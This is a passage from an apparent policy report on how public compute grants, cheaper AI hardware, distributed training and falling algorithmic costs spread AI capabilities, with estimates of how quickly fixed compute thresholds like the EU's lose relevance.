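Few small companies need to train a model from scratch, and a grant covers much more work if they start with an open-weight model. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 100 million tokens takes just over three chip-hours, so a Rapid Access award would cover about 6,000 such runs. A company could instead fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens nearly 70 times, with different data or settings, at about 290 chip-hours per run.

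Larger awards can cover the training that makes a model much better at reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the reasoning training took a fifth as much compute, it needed 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 460,000 chip-hours. The actual number of chip-hours would be higher, because the model has to generate long answers during this training, and chips run less efficiently when generating text.

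The British government has made at least one award of about that size. Cosine, a London start-up that builds coding models for the defence industry and other regulated sectors, received 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI, according to BeBeez. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Hazell (2026) describes Lumen Sovereign, the model Cosine is training, as a frontier coding model due in late 2026. Hazell works at the centre that runs Isambard-AI, so "frontier" may be generous. If the model does come near the leading ones, it will almost certainly have built on someone else's work, because 500,000 chip-hours is only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

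Grants therefore affect the spread of capabilities most when they fund fine-tuning. An award that pays for less than 1% of a systemic-risk model's training can still pay for many fine-tuning runs on a strong model that is free to download. But small fine-tuning jobs are so cheap that a grant makes little difference to who can afford them. At US$2.50 an hour, the three-hour run on Qwen3-8B costs about US$8.

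### What the funder knows about a recipient

Canadian applicants must verify their identity before opening an account. ISED's *Application Guide* also requires a list of directors with their places of residence, two years of financial statements, and a copy of the contract with the cloud company. ISED may run a credit check. A successful company pays its cloud bill first and then claims back the public share. It can claim up to four times a year, and an official verifies each claim. The company must also report annually on its spending and technical progress, and submit a final report. It cannot use a provider that is based in or operates from a country under Canadian sanctions, or one that raises national security concerns.

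ISED thus learns who is doing the work, which data centre they use and what it costs. It does not see the training jobs and has to rely on the company's account of them. A company may also leave some of its compute out of the project. ISED would have no reason to know about a second model the company trained at its own expense.

In Britain, applicants without a university identity can log in with an e-mail address and a one-time code, according to the UK government's *AIRRPortal guidance* (2025), so the login does little to verify who they are. The main check is on the organisation. A company must be registered at Companies House, and the project leader must have a contract with it that outlasts the project. The University of Bristol's *Compliance Assessment Form* covers the research, its funding and the purpose of any outputs.

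The depth of review depends on the size of the award. For Rapid Access, officials do what UKRI calls a "light touch" review, checking whether the project is in scope, whether the machine would add value, and whether anyone has raised a concern about compliance. In guidance from November 2025, UKRI (2025) aimed to give successful applicants access within two months. By October 2026 the aim was two weeks. The open access call had a more thorough review, in which applicants scored up to five of one another's proposals on criteria that included how the project would handle ethics and responsible research.

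The British arrangement has an advantage over Canada's because a public university operates the main machine. Alam (2026), the chief technology officer of the centre that runs Isambard-AI, describes a portal that lets the people who award computing time also track its use. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, a recipient may use the machine only for the project it described. The university can ask for information about the recipient's software and data to check this, stop a program to protect the system, and share project details with the authorities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a government answer to a question in Parliament, Lloyd (2026) said that a suspected breach could lead to an investigation and the loss of access. It is less clear whether the university routinely looks at what people train. These are mostly powers to act once someone has a suspicion, and the University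 of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* counts thousands of users across the national programme.

The cloud pilot gives the government less information. Companies agree to surveys and interviews about their progress, but they can withdraw from the evaluation at any time, and outside evaluators normally anonymise the answers before the government sees them. The evaluation is meant to find out whether cloud credits are useful. Any closer monitoring would have to come from the cloud provider or the public computing centre that hands out the credits.

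Singapore probably has the closest contact with its recipients. Companies apply through Corppass, the government's login system for businesses, and then spend about six months working with a consultant from an approved list. At least five people have to try the product and give written feedback. The consultant would very likely notice if a company used its credits to develop something entirely different, but might not if the company did so on its own machine.

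Someone who rents the same chips privately discloses much less. The cloud company gets only the usual billing and usage data, and the customer does not normally have to describe the project, name the directors or submit a report on the results. At US$2.50 an hour, the computing time in a Rapid Access award would cost US$50,000, which many companies and some individuals could afford.

A Canadian recipient leaves the same records with its cloud company as any other customer, and more with ISED, so while the grant lasts it is easier to find than a private customer doing the same work. Grants for cloud services and public machines also provide no hardware to keep. Someone who wanted to avoid attention would do better to pay the US$50,000, or to buy a few chips and use them at home.

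ISED and UKRI keep records to account for public money, not to regulate AI, and their staff assess business plans and research proposals. A regulator could use the same records to learn which small organisations train models, but only if it had access to them and someone qualified to read them. Some of the information is already public, since the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* lets UKRI publish the contents of funded projects.

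### What happens to the finished model

The published rules of the Canadian, British and Singaporean programmes neither require anyone to test a finished model for dangerous capabilities nor set a general limit on who may receive its weights. Canadian applicants must submit a risk assessment that describes any human review of the model's output, but the assessment is mostly about whether the product will work and make money. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, has used Isambard-AI for its own research, but Isambard-AI's access terms do not require other users to submit their models to the institute.

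Users of Isambard-AI may not use it for crime or terrorism, must follow AI law, and are responsible for complying with export controls on anything they produce. These rules would give the university grounds to act against a recipient who was openly building a criminal tool, but they would be less useful against a legitimate project whose model turned out to have a dangerous ability nobody had looked for.

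The first six start-ups to receive computing time through Sovereign AI included Prima Mente, which models brain diseases, and Twig Bio, which is building a model called CANOPY to design microbes for manufacturing. Nothing suggests that either model is dangerous. But a specialised biological model would probably fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, and a million chip-hours is far too little to trigger the stricter thresholds. The people who award the grant may be the only officials who look at such a project before it starts. Sovereign AI carries out due diligence on the companies, but the four main criteria listed in its *Procurement* are strategic relevance, potential to grow, technical quality and need for compute.

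Programmes also differ in what they want recipients to do with their results. Canada requires a strategy for protecting intellectual property, so that the benefits stay in the country. This gives companies a reason to keep their weights private. The standard terms for Isambard-AI instead prohibit commercial use and require users to share useful results with the public. These terms seem not to fit start-ups like Cosine, which intend to sell what they make, so such companies may have separate agreements. For an academic project, though, the terms could encourage the release of a model that anyone can download. The people who downloaded it would not have applied for anything, and the funder would not know who they were.

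A company can also move a model out of view without publishing it. Cosine's selling point is that its system can run entirely on a customer's own machines, with no outside connection. Another of the six, Doubleword, makes software that helps regulated organisations run models in their own secure environments. Customers have good reasons to want this, especially after the American order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. Lloyds, BT and BAE Systems are among the companies that have signed up to help shape Cosine's model. These are large firms that already answer to regulators for other work, but once they install the model, neither the university that supplied the chips nor a cloud company will be able to see how they use it.

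## Public research on cheaper AI

Other public programmes fund research that could make AI cheaper for people who never applied for a grant. How far the results spread depends on whether recipients publish them, patent them, keep them secret or build them into machines that users have to buy.

### ARIA's thousandfold target

Britain's best-known programme of this kind is Scaling Compute, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky early-stage research. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* puts the budget at nearly £100 million. Half pays for a laboratory that builds and tests complete AI systems, and most of the rest funds research projects, initially 12. The government is adding £20 million for the laboratory.

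The programme aims to make AI hardware more than 1,000 times cheaper. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (Bramhavar, 2023), the programme's director argued that this should be physically possible because nature already processes information far more efficiently than computers do. Unlike typical natural systems, ordinary chips represent information as ones and zeros, spend energy suppressing random noise, and keep memory separate from the circuits that calculate.

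Most of a language model's computing is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies many inputs by many weights and adds up the products. A network of resistors can do the same thing with electric currents. If each input is a voltage and each weight sets how easily a resistor conducts, the current through each resistor is the product of the two, and the currents add up where the wires meet. Bramhavar cites projections of more than 1,000-fold gains in efficiency from circuits of this general kind, though with limited precision. These projections cover one operation, and a working computer also has to fetch data from memory and move them between chips.

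*Scaling Compute*, the programme's main page, lists ARIA's reasons for funding this work as less dependence on the most advanced chip factories, better access to AI, and economic growth. Wider access is therefore part of the purpose, and if the programme succeeds, more people will be able to afford capable models.

If research into cheaper training hardware succeeds, thousands of small organisations could afford to train models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed and price assumed for the compute grants, a training run of that size takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about US$17 million. On hardware 1,000 times cheaper, it would cost about US$17,000. The threshold would still apply, because the number of operations would not change. Cheaper inference hardware would instead help people who run finished models, whom compute thresholds do not cover. ARIA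 initially favoured training hardware because most other researchers were working on inference, but its laboratory now concentrates on inference.

### What ARIA's projects have shown so far

One of the research projects has produced a working chip, CN101, designed to use random electrical noise in calculations instead of suppressing it. Normal Computing, a start-up with a London office, developed it for diffusion models, which generate images and video. The chip passed its first test in August 2025. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) calls the result an "early signal" and says it is unclear whether the approach will work at larger sizes or with other models. The often-quoted 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency is a target for later chips. Normal Computing's product page, *NORMAL ASICs*, says that benchmarking has yet to validate CN101's performance.

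The Scaling Inference Lab, run for ARIA by the Cambridge non-profit company CommonAI, tests whether a promising component still helps once it is part of a full system. ARIA's September progress report, *Scaling Compute* (2026), describes a plan to build a new rack of computers every six months, each around one unproven technology, and compare it with commercial systems on real AI work. The report describes the first three systems but gives no cost measurements for them.

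The first system, built with Quettaflop AI, is meant to get useful performance from cheap and older graphics chips. It uses pipeline parallelism, in which each chip or group of chips holds a few consecutive layers of a model and passes its results to the next. The usual alternative splits every layer across several chips, which must constantly combine their results. *SiPipe* (2025) describes this communication as a bottleneck beyond four to eight chips. A pipeline sends less data, so it may work with slower connections.

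The second system combines different kinds of chips and gives each the work that suits it. Callosum, the partner on this system, already sells software for this. *Building the intelligence system for the next era of AI*, by Norrsken VC, one of Callosum's investors, reports that the software cut compute costs by 70% on complex tasks in financial services. That result did not come from the Lab. The comparison was with a single frontier model on ordinary chips, so part of the saving may come from using smaller models.

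The other two systems use light. Oriole Networks replaces the electronic switches that connect chips in a data centre with optical ones. SiliconANGLE's *Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD* (2026) reports the company's claim that this cuts chips' idle time from about 60% to less than 1%. If so, each chip would do roughly two and a half times as much work. Lumai uses light for the calculations themselves and claims to reduce the cost of inference by 90%, according to Optics & Photonics News.

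If all three companies are right and their gains multiply in full, the total would be a little over 80-fold (about 2.5-fold from Oriole, 3.3-fold from Callosum and 10-fold from Lumai), less than a tenth of ARIA's target. In practice the gains would overlap, because a chip that Callosum's software already keeps busy has less idle time for Oriole to remove. Commercial chips are also improving, so ARIA has to keep updating the systems it compares against.

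### Who can use the hardware

ARIA does not keep the intellectual property in work it funds, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) requires recipients to tell the agency about all their results, but ARIA treats those results as the recipient's confidential information. The letter also has a schedule of royalties, and these terms are meant for companies that expect to sell something.

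The Lab describes itself as open, which mainly means that outside companies can bring in their technology and that the parts connect through open-source interfaces. Its results go first to CommonAI's members, who can build them into their own products. Some of the work will become open source after a set period, according to *CommonAI* (2026) by Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that helped set up CommonAI.

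Anyone who wants to use Oriole's network or Lumai's processor will therefore have to buy it or rent time on it. Oriole plans a wider rollout in 2027, and its customers will probably be data-centre operators, since hobbyists don't need a network for thousands of chips. Hardware like this spreads slowly and leaves sales records, and some of it may need an export licence.

The pipeline project could spread faster because it uses chips that already exist. If CommonAI released good software for running large models on older graphics cards, a hospital or hobbyist could install it on machines they already own. Of the four projects, it is the most conventional and probably the most likely to reach unmonitored actors.

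The government is also offering to buy new hardware. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from DSIT, then Britain's technology department, commits £150 million to new inference chips for a £750 million public supercomputer. Its reasons include AI's energy use, the concentration of supply in a few large companies, and Britain's dependence on technology controlled elsewhere. A guaranteed customer may speed up production more than research funding does, because start-ups often struggle to make their first large sale. But the first chips would go into a public supercomputer that people must apply to use.

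### Training across separate sites

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, is funding software that lets scattered computers train a model together, through a competition called Composite Learning. Johannes Otterbach, who ran the competition at its launch, explained in Science|Business' *Germany’s Sprind innovation agency has up to €12M for teams* that SPRIND is funding this work because no European company buys 16,000 AI chips at a time, as Meta does, but many own a hundred or a few hundred, of different ages and makes.

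The competition lasts 30 months and has three stages. According to SPRIND's *Composite Learning*, a team could receive up to €530,000 in the first stage, €520,000 in the second and €600,000 in the third, or €1.65 million in total, before tax. Seven teams started in early 2025. On 29 October 2026 the jury chose two, SymphonyLearn and CambridgeFlower, for the last stage, which runs until July 2027. Even if all seven had reached the second stage, the teams would receive at most about €8.6 million altogether, well below the announced maximum of €12 million.

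In ordinary training, every chip works on a different batch of text and the chips then combine their proposed changes to the model. They do this after every step, often every few seconds, which requires very fast connections. Training across separate sites reduces the number of exchanges:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, perhaps several hundred, on its own share of the data.
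3. It works out how much each weight has changed and compresses these changes, for example by rounding them to fewer bits.
4. The sites exchange the compressed changes and average them.
5. Every site applies the average and begins another round.

For example, one full set of changes to a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A site that sent a set after each of 100,000 steps would send 1.6 million gigabytes. If it instead sent one every 500 steps and rounded each number to 4 bits, it would send 200 sets of 4 gigabytes, or 800 gigabytes, reducing the total by a factor of 2,000.

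The drawback is that the copies diverge while the sites train separately, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that eight groups of chips could communicate 500 times less often and still train a small language model about as well. The American start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents in late 2024. Both models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

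SPRIND also wants the software to work with chips from different manufacturers. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports training two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each on a mixed cluster at up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia one. This helps an organisation with different chips at one site, but slow connections between distant sites remain a problem.

These methods do not reduce the number of operations in a training run, and some increase it. They save money by using chips that people already own instead of building one large cluster. For oversight, this means that a large training run would no longer have to take place in a large data centre.

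SPRIND requires the teams to release a working core of their software as open source, though they can sell services and extra features built on it. Anyone will be able to copy the core without telling SPRIND. But Prime Intellect has already published the code for its own system, so the German software will mainly matter if it is easier to use or works better on mixed equipment. Users will also need enough chips to train a model.

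### Next Frontier AI

SPRIND's much larger competition, Next Frontier AI, takes almost the opposite approach to publication. It offers €125 million over 24 months to create up to three European companies that could compete with the leading American and Chinese developers. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, up to ten teams can receive €3 million each in the first stage, six can receive €8 million each in the second, and three can receive €15.5 million each in the third. The first teams were due to start in July 2026.

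The rules exclude copies of existing models and small efficiency gains, such as better quantisation (storing weights in fewer bits). By the second stage, teams should be finding "technical secrets" that give them an advantage over competitors. SPRIND's *Challenges* justifies the spending by citing Europe's strategic dependence on foreign AI in industry, healthcare, public administration and security. If a team finds a much cheaper way to train models, it will have good reason to keep the method private, at least until it has raised the €1 billion that SPRIND hopes each winner will attract. Others would then benefit as customers of a company that regulators already know about.

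### Compression and frugal AI

Spain has put public money into making existing models smaller. In March 2025 the government approved a €67.5 million investment in Multiverse Computing, a company in San Sebastián, through a state-owned technology investor. The investment bought a stake in the company, so the state will share in any profits. It was also part of a wider effort to build a Spanish technology industry.

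Multiverse's method replaces large tables of weights with chains of smaller ones. In a simplified version, a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two tables of 4,096 by 512, multiplied together, can approximate it with about 4.2 million. The approximation works if many of the original numbers carry overlapping information, and further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Multiverse claims it can shrink some models by up to 95% with little loss of accuracy.

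Multiverse patents its technology and sells access to it, so a competitor cannot simply adopt the method. Users may not need the method, however, because Multiverse has also released some compressed models for anyone to download, and the patent does not slow the spread of a model once its weights are public. One of these models is HyperNova 60B, a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with about half as many parameters.

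France and India use the term "frugal AI" for a broader effort to get by with less computing. In France the idea came largely from environmental policy. Under a 2024 guide from AFNOR, the national standards body, developers should show that no less resource-intensive solution would do the job before they call an AI service frugal. The government also funds a €73 million research programme, led by three national research organisations, with frugal AI among its main themes. Academic researchers usually publish this kind of work, so others can use the methods without buying anything, though they may still need specialists to turn a paper into working software.

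The strongest recent statement of the case for cheaper AI in India is a university proposal, not a funded programme. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* that public services should first ask whether they need AI at all, then choose the smallest model that does the job reliably. They cite limited budgets, uneven access to computing, energy use and dependence on foreign suppliers. They also want a cap on total resource use, because cheaper AI may lead people to use more of it.

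A programme that followed this advice would mostly produce narrow systems for farming, medicine or government services, which would do little to spread general capabilities. But Ravindran and colleagues also want India to build shared programs that check a model's answers automatically, as a proof checker does in mathematics, and these could have wider effects. Developers can use such checks to reward correct answers during training, which reduces the need to pay people to mark them. Each program could be reused with every later model, and if India published them, developers elsewhere could use them to improve small open-weight models too.

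### Models built with public money

A publicly funded model can spread faster than a chip or a research method because it is ready to use. The clearest example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The three institutions wanted a model that complied with European law and that the Swiss could inspect and run without depending on foreign companies. They published the weights, the training code and enough detail to reconstruct the training data, under a licence that allows commercial use.

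The larger version was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 63% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At the speed assumed for the compute grants, it would take about 4.4 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost US$11 million at US$2.50 an hour. A person who downloads Apertus pays none of this. But Apertus only roughly matched, on a set of general tests at its release, a Llama model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier. Researchers could learn much more from Apertus about how a large model is made, but people who just wanted the most capable free model had little reason to switch.

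The US National Science Foundation announced in August 2025 that it would provide $75 million for open AI models for science, with another $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, leads the five-year project. Ai2 publishes its models' training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the final weights. The foundation said it was funding the project partly because university researchers could not afford to build such models and partly because it wanted the United States to lead in open AI. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run them need chips.

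Britain's support for open-source developers is much smaller and has less to do with building models. In June 2026 the government set aside 160,000 chip-hours on public machines, worth just over £500,000, for the best projects from a weekend programming competition. Alford (2026), in *Open Source AI Builder Pack*, puts the award at 10,000 to 20,000 chip-hours per project, so the total would cover 8 to 16 projects. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026) lists winners including a tool for finding libraries and toilets in London and another that identifies hospital patients who have dropped off waiting lists. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that the best AI tools would not come from a few companies working behind closed doors. Anyone may reuse the resulting code, but neither of these two tools makes AI models more capable.

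### How openness affects the speed of spread

The table compares the programmes with a clear budget or an easily estimated cost. The figure for Apertus covers only the computing for the final training run of the larger model.

| Programme | Public money | How other people get the result | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Scaling Compute | Nearly £120 million | Buy or rent hardware; some software may become open source | Years for most hardware |
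| SPRIND, Next Frontier AI | €125 million | Become customers of the new companies | Years |
| Spain, Multiverse | €67.5 million | Pay for the method, or download some compressed models | Hours for a released model |
| US, Ai2 models | $75 million | Download models, data and code | Hours after release |
| SPRIND, Composite Learning | Up to €12 million | Download the core software | Weeks to set up, after release |
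| Switzerland, Apertus 70B | About US$11 million | Download the model and training code | Hours |
| UK, open-source developers | About £500,000 | Download the tools | Hours after release |

The first three programmes account for roughly €330 million and the other four for less than €100 million, so most of this money supports companies that intend to sell their results. But the sums don't reliably show how many people will benefit, because each additional user of a new chip needs another chip to be made, while an extra download of Apertus costs the Swiss universities almost nothing.

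Publication also helps some groups more than others, depending on what is published. A small company with a suitable computer can use finished weights the day they are released. The training code for Apertus is just as easy to download, but repeating the full training run would take millions of chip-hours. Large companies, national laboratories and universities with big compute grants are therefore best placed to use the code, and a regulator can easily find most of them.

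Patents restrict access less firmly than secrecy or the need to buy hardware. A patent application has to explain publicly how the invention works. The patent can stop a legitimate company from selling the method without permission, but someone who ignores it and uses the method privately is much harder to stop.

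## How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz and colleagues describe the path from money to a model's performance in two steps. A developer spends i dollars on chips or cloud time and gets a budget of b operations. It then trains a model with that budget, and the model reaches performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware price performance, f_h, is how much computing a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, is how much performance a developer gets out of that computing. Together they make up compute efficiency. ARIA's hardware programme aims to improve f_h, and a published training method improves f_a, so both can change what other people's money buys. A compute grant raises i for one recipient and leaves both functions unchanged.

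Both functions improve over time, so a fixed budget buys better performance each year. This is the performance effect. If performance also rises smoothly with spending, then less than US$1 million is now enough to match what US$1 million bought last year. This is the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, the performance effect moves the curve up and the access effect moves it to the left. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, derived both effects for training data before Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to compute.

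### Three budgets and one capability

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual.

Their example has no figures, but adding some shows how long the others have to wait. Suppose the three budgets are US$100 million, US$1 million and US$10,000. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. (Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years, which is the same rate.) The cost of a given performance then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4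 = 4.2 a year, and each step down in budget takes:

ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost) = ln 100 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 3.2 years

Once the large investor has trained a model with Capability X, the company can do so 3.2 years later and the individual 6.4 years later. By then, the large investor is far ahead, because its US$100 million buys as much performance as US$1 trillion would have bought when it first reached X.

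This example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only the models they train. Pilz and colleagues drop all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their budgets quickly. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about US$4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to US$100 million three years later. These companies also keep some methods secret and design their own chips. All of this lengthens their lead. But if a leader releases its weights, the individual with US$10,000 can use the model without waiting until they can afford to train one.

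The leader's advantage can also shrink because there is little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them, and gains in efficiency help only developers who have yet to catch up.

Some dangerous capabilities may never have been expensive to develop. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. An early version took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which is about 70 chip-hours, or less than US$200, at the speed and price assumed for the compute grants. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but cheaper compute makes little difference to the spread of any that appear first in models as inexpensive as AlphaFold.

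### How fast the compute requirement falls

The length of the wait depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports published estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for the same capability.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year.

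A later estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

In this equation, k is how much extra compute helps and q is the quality of a developer's methods and data. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)). The average k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The yearly factor would be 4 using k from Llama 2 alone and 20 using k from Llama 3.1 alone.

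The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from advanced AI. For a series of scores on an index of ten tests, Scher traced how the minimum compute needed to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

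The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while Scher's figures include gains from reasoning training and distillation. Distilled models look extremely efficient because their totals leave out the teacher's compute, so Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded them from their main estimate. Scher includes them, arguing that followers do use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice makes more sense for studying the spread of capabilities, where the question is how soon someone else can match a known result by any available means.

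The data are also thin, so a few unusual models can distort the results. In Scher's data, the compute requirement appears to fall 30,000-fold a year at one score but only twofold at another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year, so it is more likely that xAI had used its compute inefficiently.

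Scher's method probably overstates progress for other reasons too. Newer models may do well on tests partly because developers prepared them for those tests, and reasoning models use more compute on each answer, which the training total doesn't include. But a threefold gain looks too low for catching up. A critic in the discussion below the full version of Scher's essay considered the method unreliable but still forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

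Ho's best guess, counting all kinds of training, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Ho suspects that much of this comes from better data, not better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. If data matter this much, a public programme that publishes a carefully prepared training set could spread capabilities more than one that publishes a new network design.

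### What this does to a fixed threshold

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. With a threefold gain each year, which is at the cautious end of the estimates, the requirement falls as follows:

After two years: 10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

After four years: 10²⁵ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A developer who trains a model today with slightly more compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold has to notify the Commission. In two years, another developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of that compute and would not have to notify anyone.

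The cost, about US$17 million today, would fall even faster because chips are improving too. If a dollar also buys twice as much computing every two years, the same capability will cost just under US$1 million in two years and about US$54,000 in four, which is close to the market value of one British Rapid Access award.

The table gives the compute requirement at three rates of progress.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After four years | Time to fall below 10²³ FLOP |
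|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 years |

A 60-fold gain each year can hardly last four years, because half an hour on a single H100 would then be enough to train a model that now takes millions of chip-hours. The other two rows are more believable, and the compute needed to match GPT-4 has already fallen in a similar way. GPT-4 was the first model known to have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and, in Scher's data, the first to score above 20 on the index. The least compute needed for that score then fell about 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or roughly 150-fold altogether. On that trend, training a model as good as the original GPT-4 took around 10²³ FLOP by mid-2025, which is the EU's lower threshold.

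A fixed threshold still catches the largest training runs, whose compute grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it can no longer be used to find models with a particular capability. To keep covering the capabilities that 10²⁵ FLOP represents today, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP within four years, even at the slowest rate in the table. The systemic-risk duties would then apply to almost every general-purpose model.

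Barnett, who also works at MIRI, wants governments to be able to halt the development of dangerous AI, and sees the fall in the compute needed for training as one of the main ways they could lose that ability. At first they could respond by lowering the threshold. Eventually people could train dangerous models on groups of chips too small for anyone to monitor, or even on one consumer graphics card. A fast consumer card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second can perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If the card had enough memory, it could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁵ FLOP model in a year once training efficiency had improved threefold annually for a little over seven years, or tenfold annually for three and a half.

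Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. Barnett has in mind a strict international agreement under which governments would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient. Several governments now pay for such research. Few of them share Barnett's view of the danger, though, and a ban would also stop a lot of harmless work.

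### The price of running a model

Training costs matter less to someone who only wants to use a finished model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running AI models through a set of tests by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, work that cost US$1,000 would cost US$10 to US$40 two years later.

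Costs fell much faster for stronger models. On the science test, the cost of matching the highest group of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest group.

Prices per token show the same trend over a longer period. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about US$30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than US$0.50 in early 2026. The models also improved. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost US$0.10 per million input tokens in February 2025 and beat the original GPT-4, which had cost US$30, on most tests.

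However, prices per token can exaggerate the saving, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Scher found that the price per token for a given score fell about 82-fold a year, far faster than the cost of completing the tests did. *The Price of Progress* estimates that using the best model available has become between 3-fold and 18-fold more expensive each year. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about US$3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

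Most of these prices are for commercial services. Someone who runs a model at home benefits from better methods, but not from price cuts caused by tougher competition. To estimate how much better methods contributed, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for high profit margins because any company can host them, and then removed the effect of cheaper chips. This left a gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 for that figure. An unmonitored actor who keeps the same hardware can probably expect a similar gain, as long as developers keep releasing better models.

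### Who gains most from better methods

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another essay by Anson Ho, argues that cheaper AI helps small developers catch up with large ones only if it helps the small developers more. If a new method doubles what everyone can do with their compute, a developer with ten times as much compute as its rival still has a tenfold advantage.

Tucker and colleagues modelled a gain in data efficiency either as multiplying the data that everyone has or as adding a fixed amount to it. Applying the same distinction to compute suggests when the gap between large and small developers would close. If a large developer has 1,000 units of compute and a small one has 10, doubling both leaves the large developer with 100 times as much. Adding 100 units to each gives them 1,100 and 110, which cuts the ratio to 10.

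Most published methods come closer to multiplying every developer's effective compute than to adding a fixed amount, since large developers can read the paper too. A compute grant adds compute only for its recipient. Access to a strong model someone else trained also works like an addition, because a small developer benefits from compute it didn't pay for.

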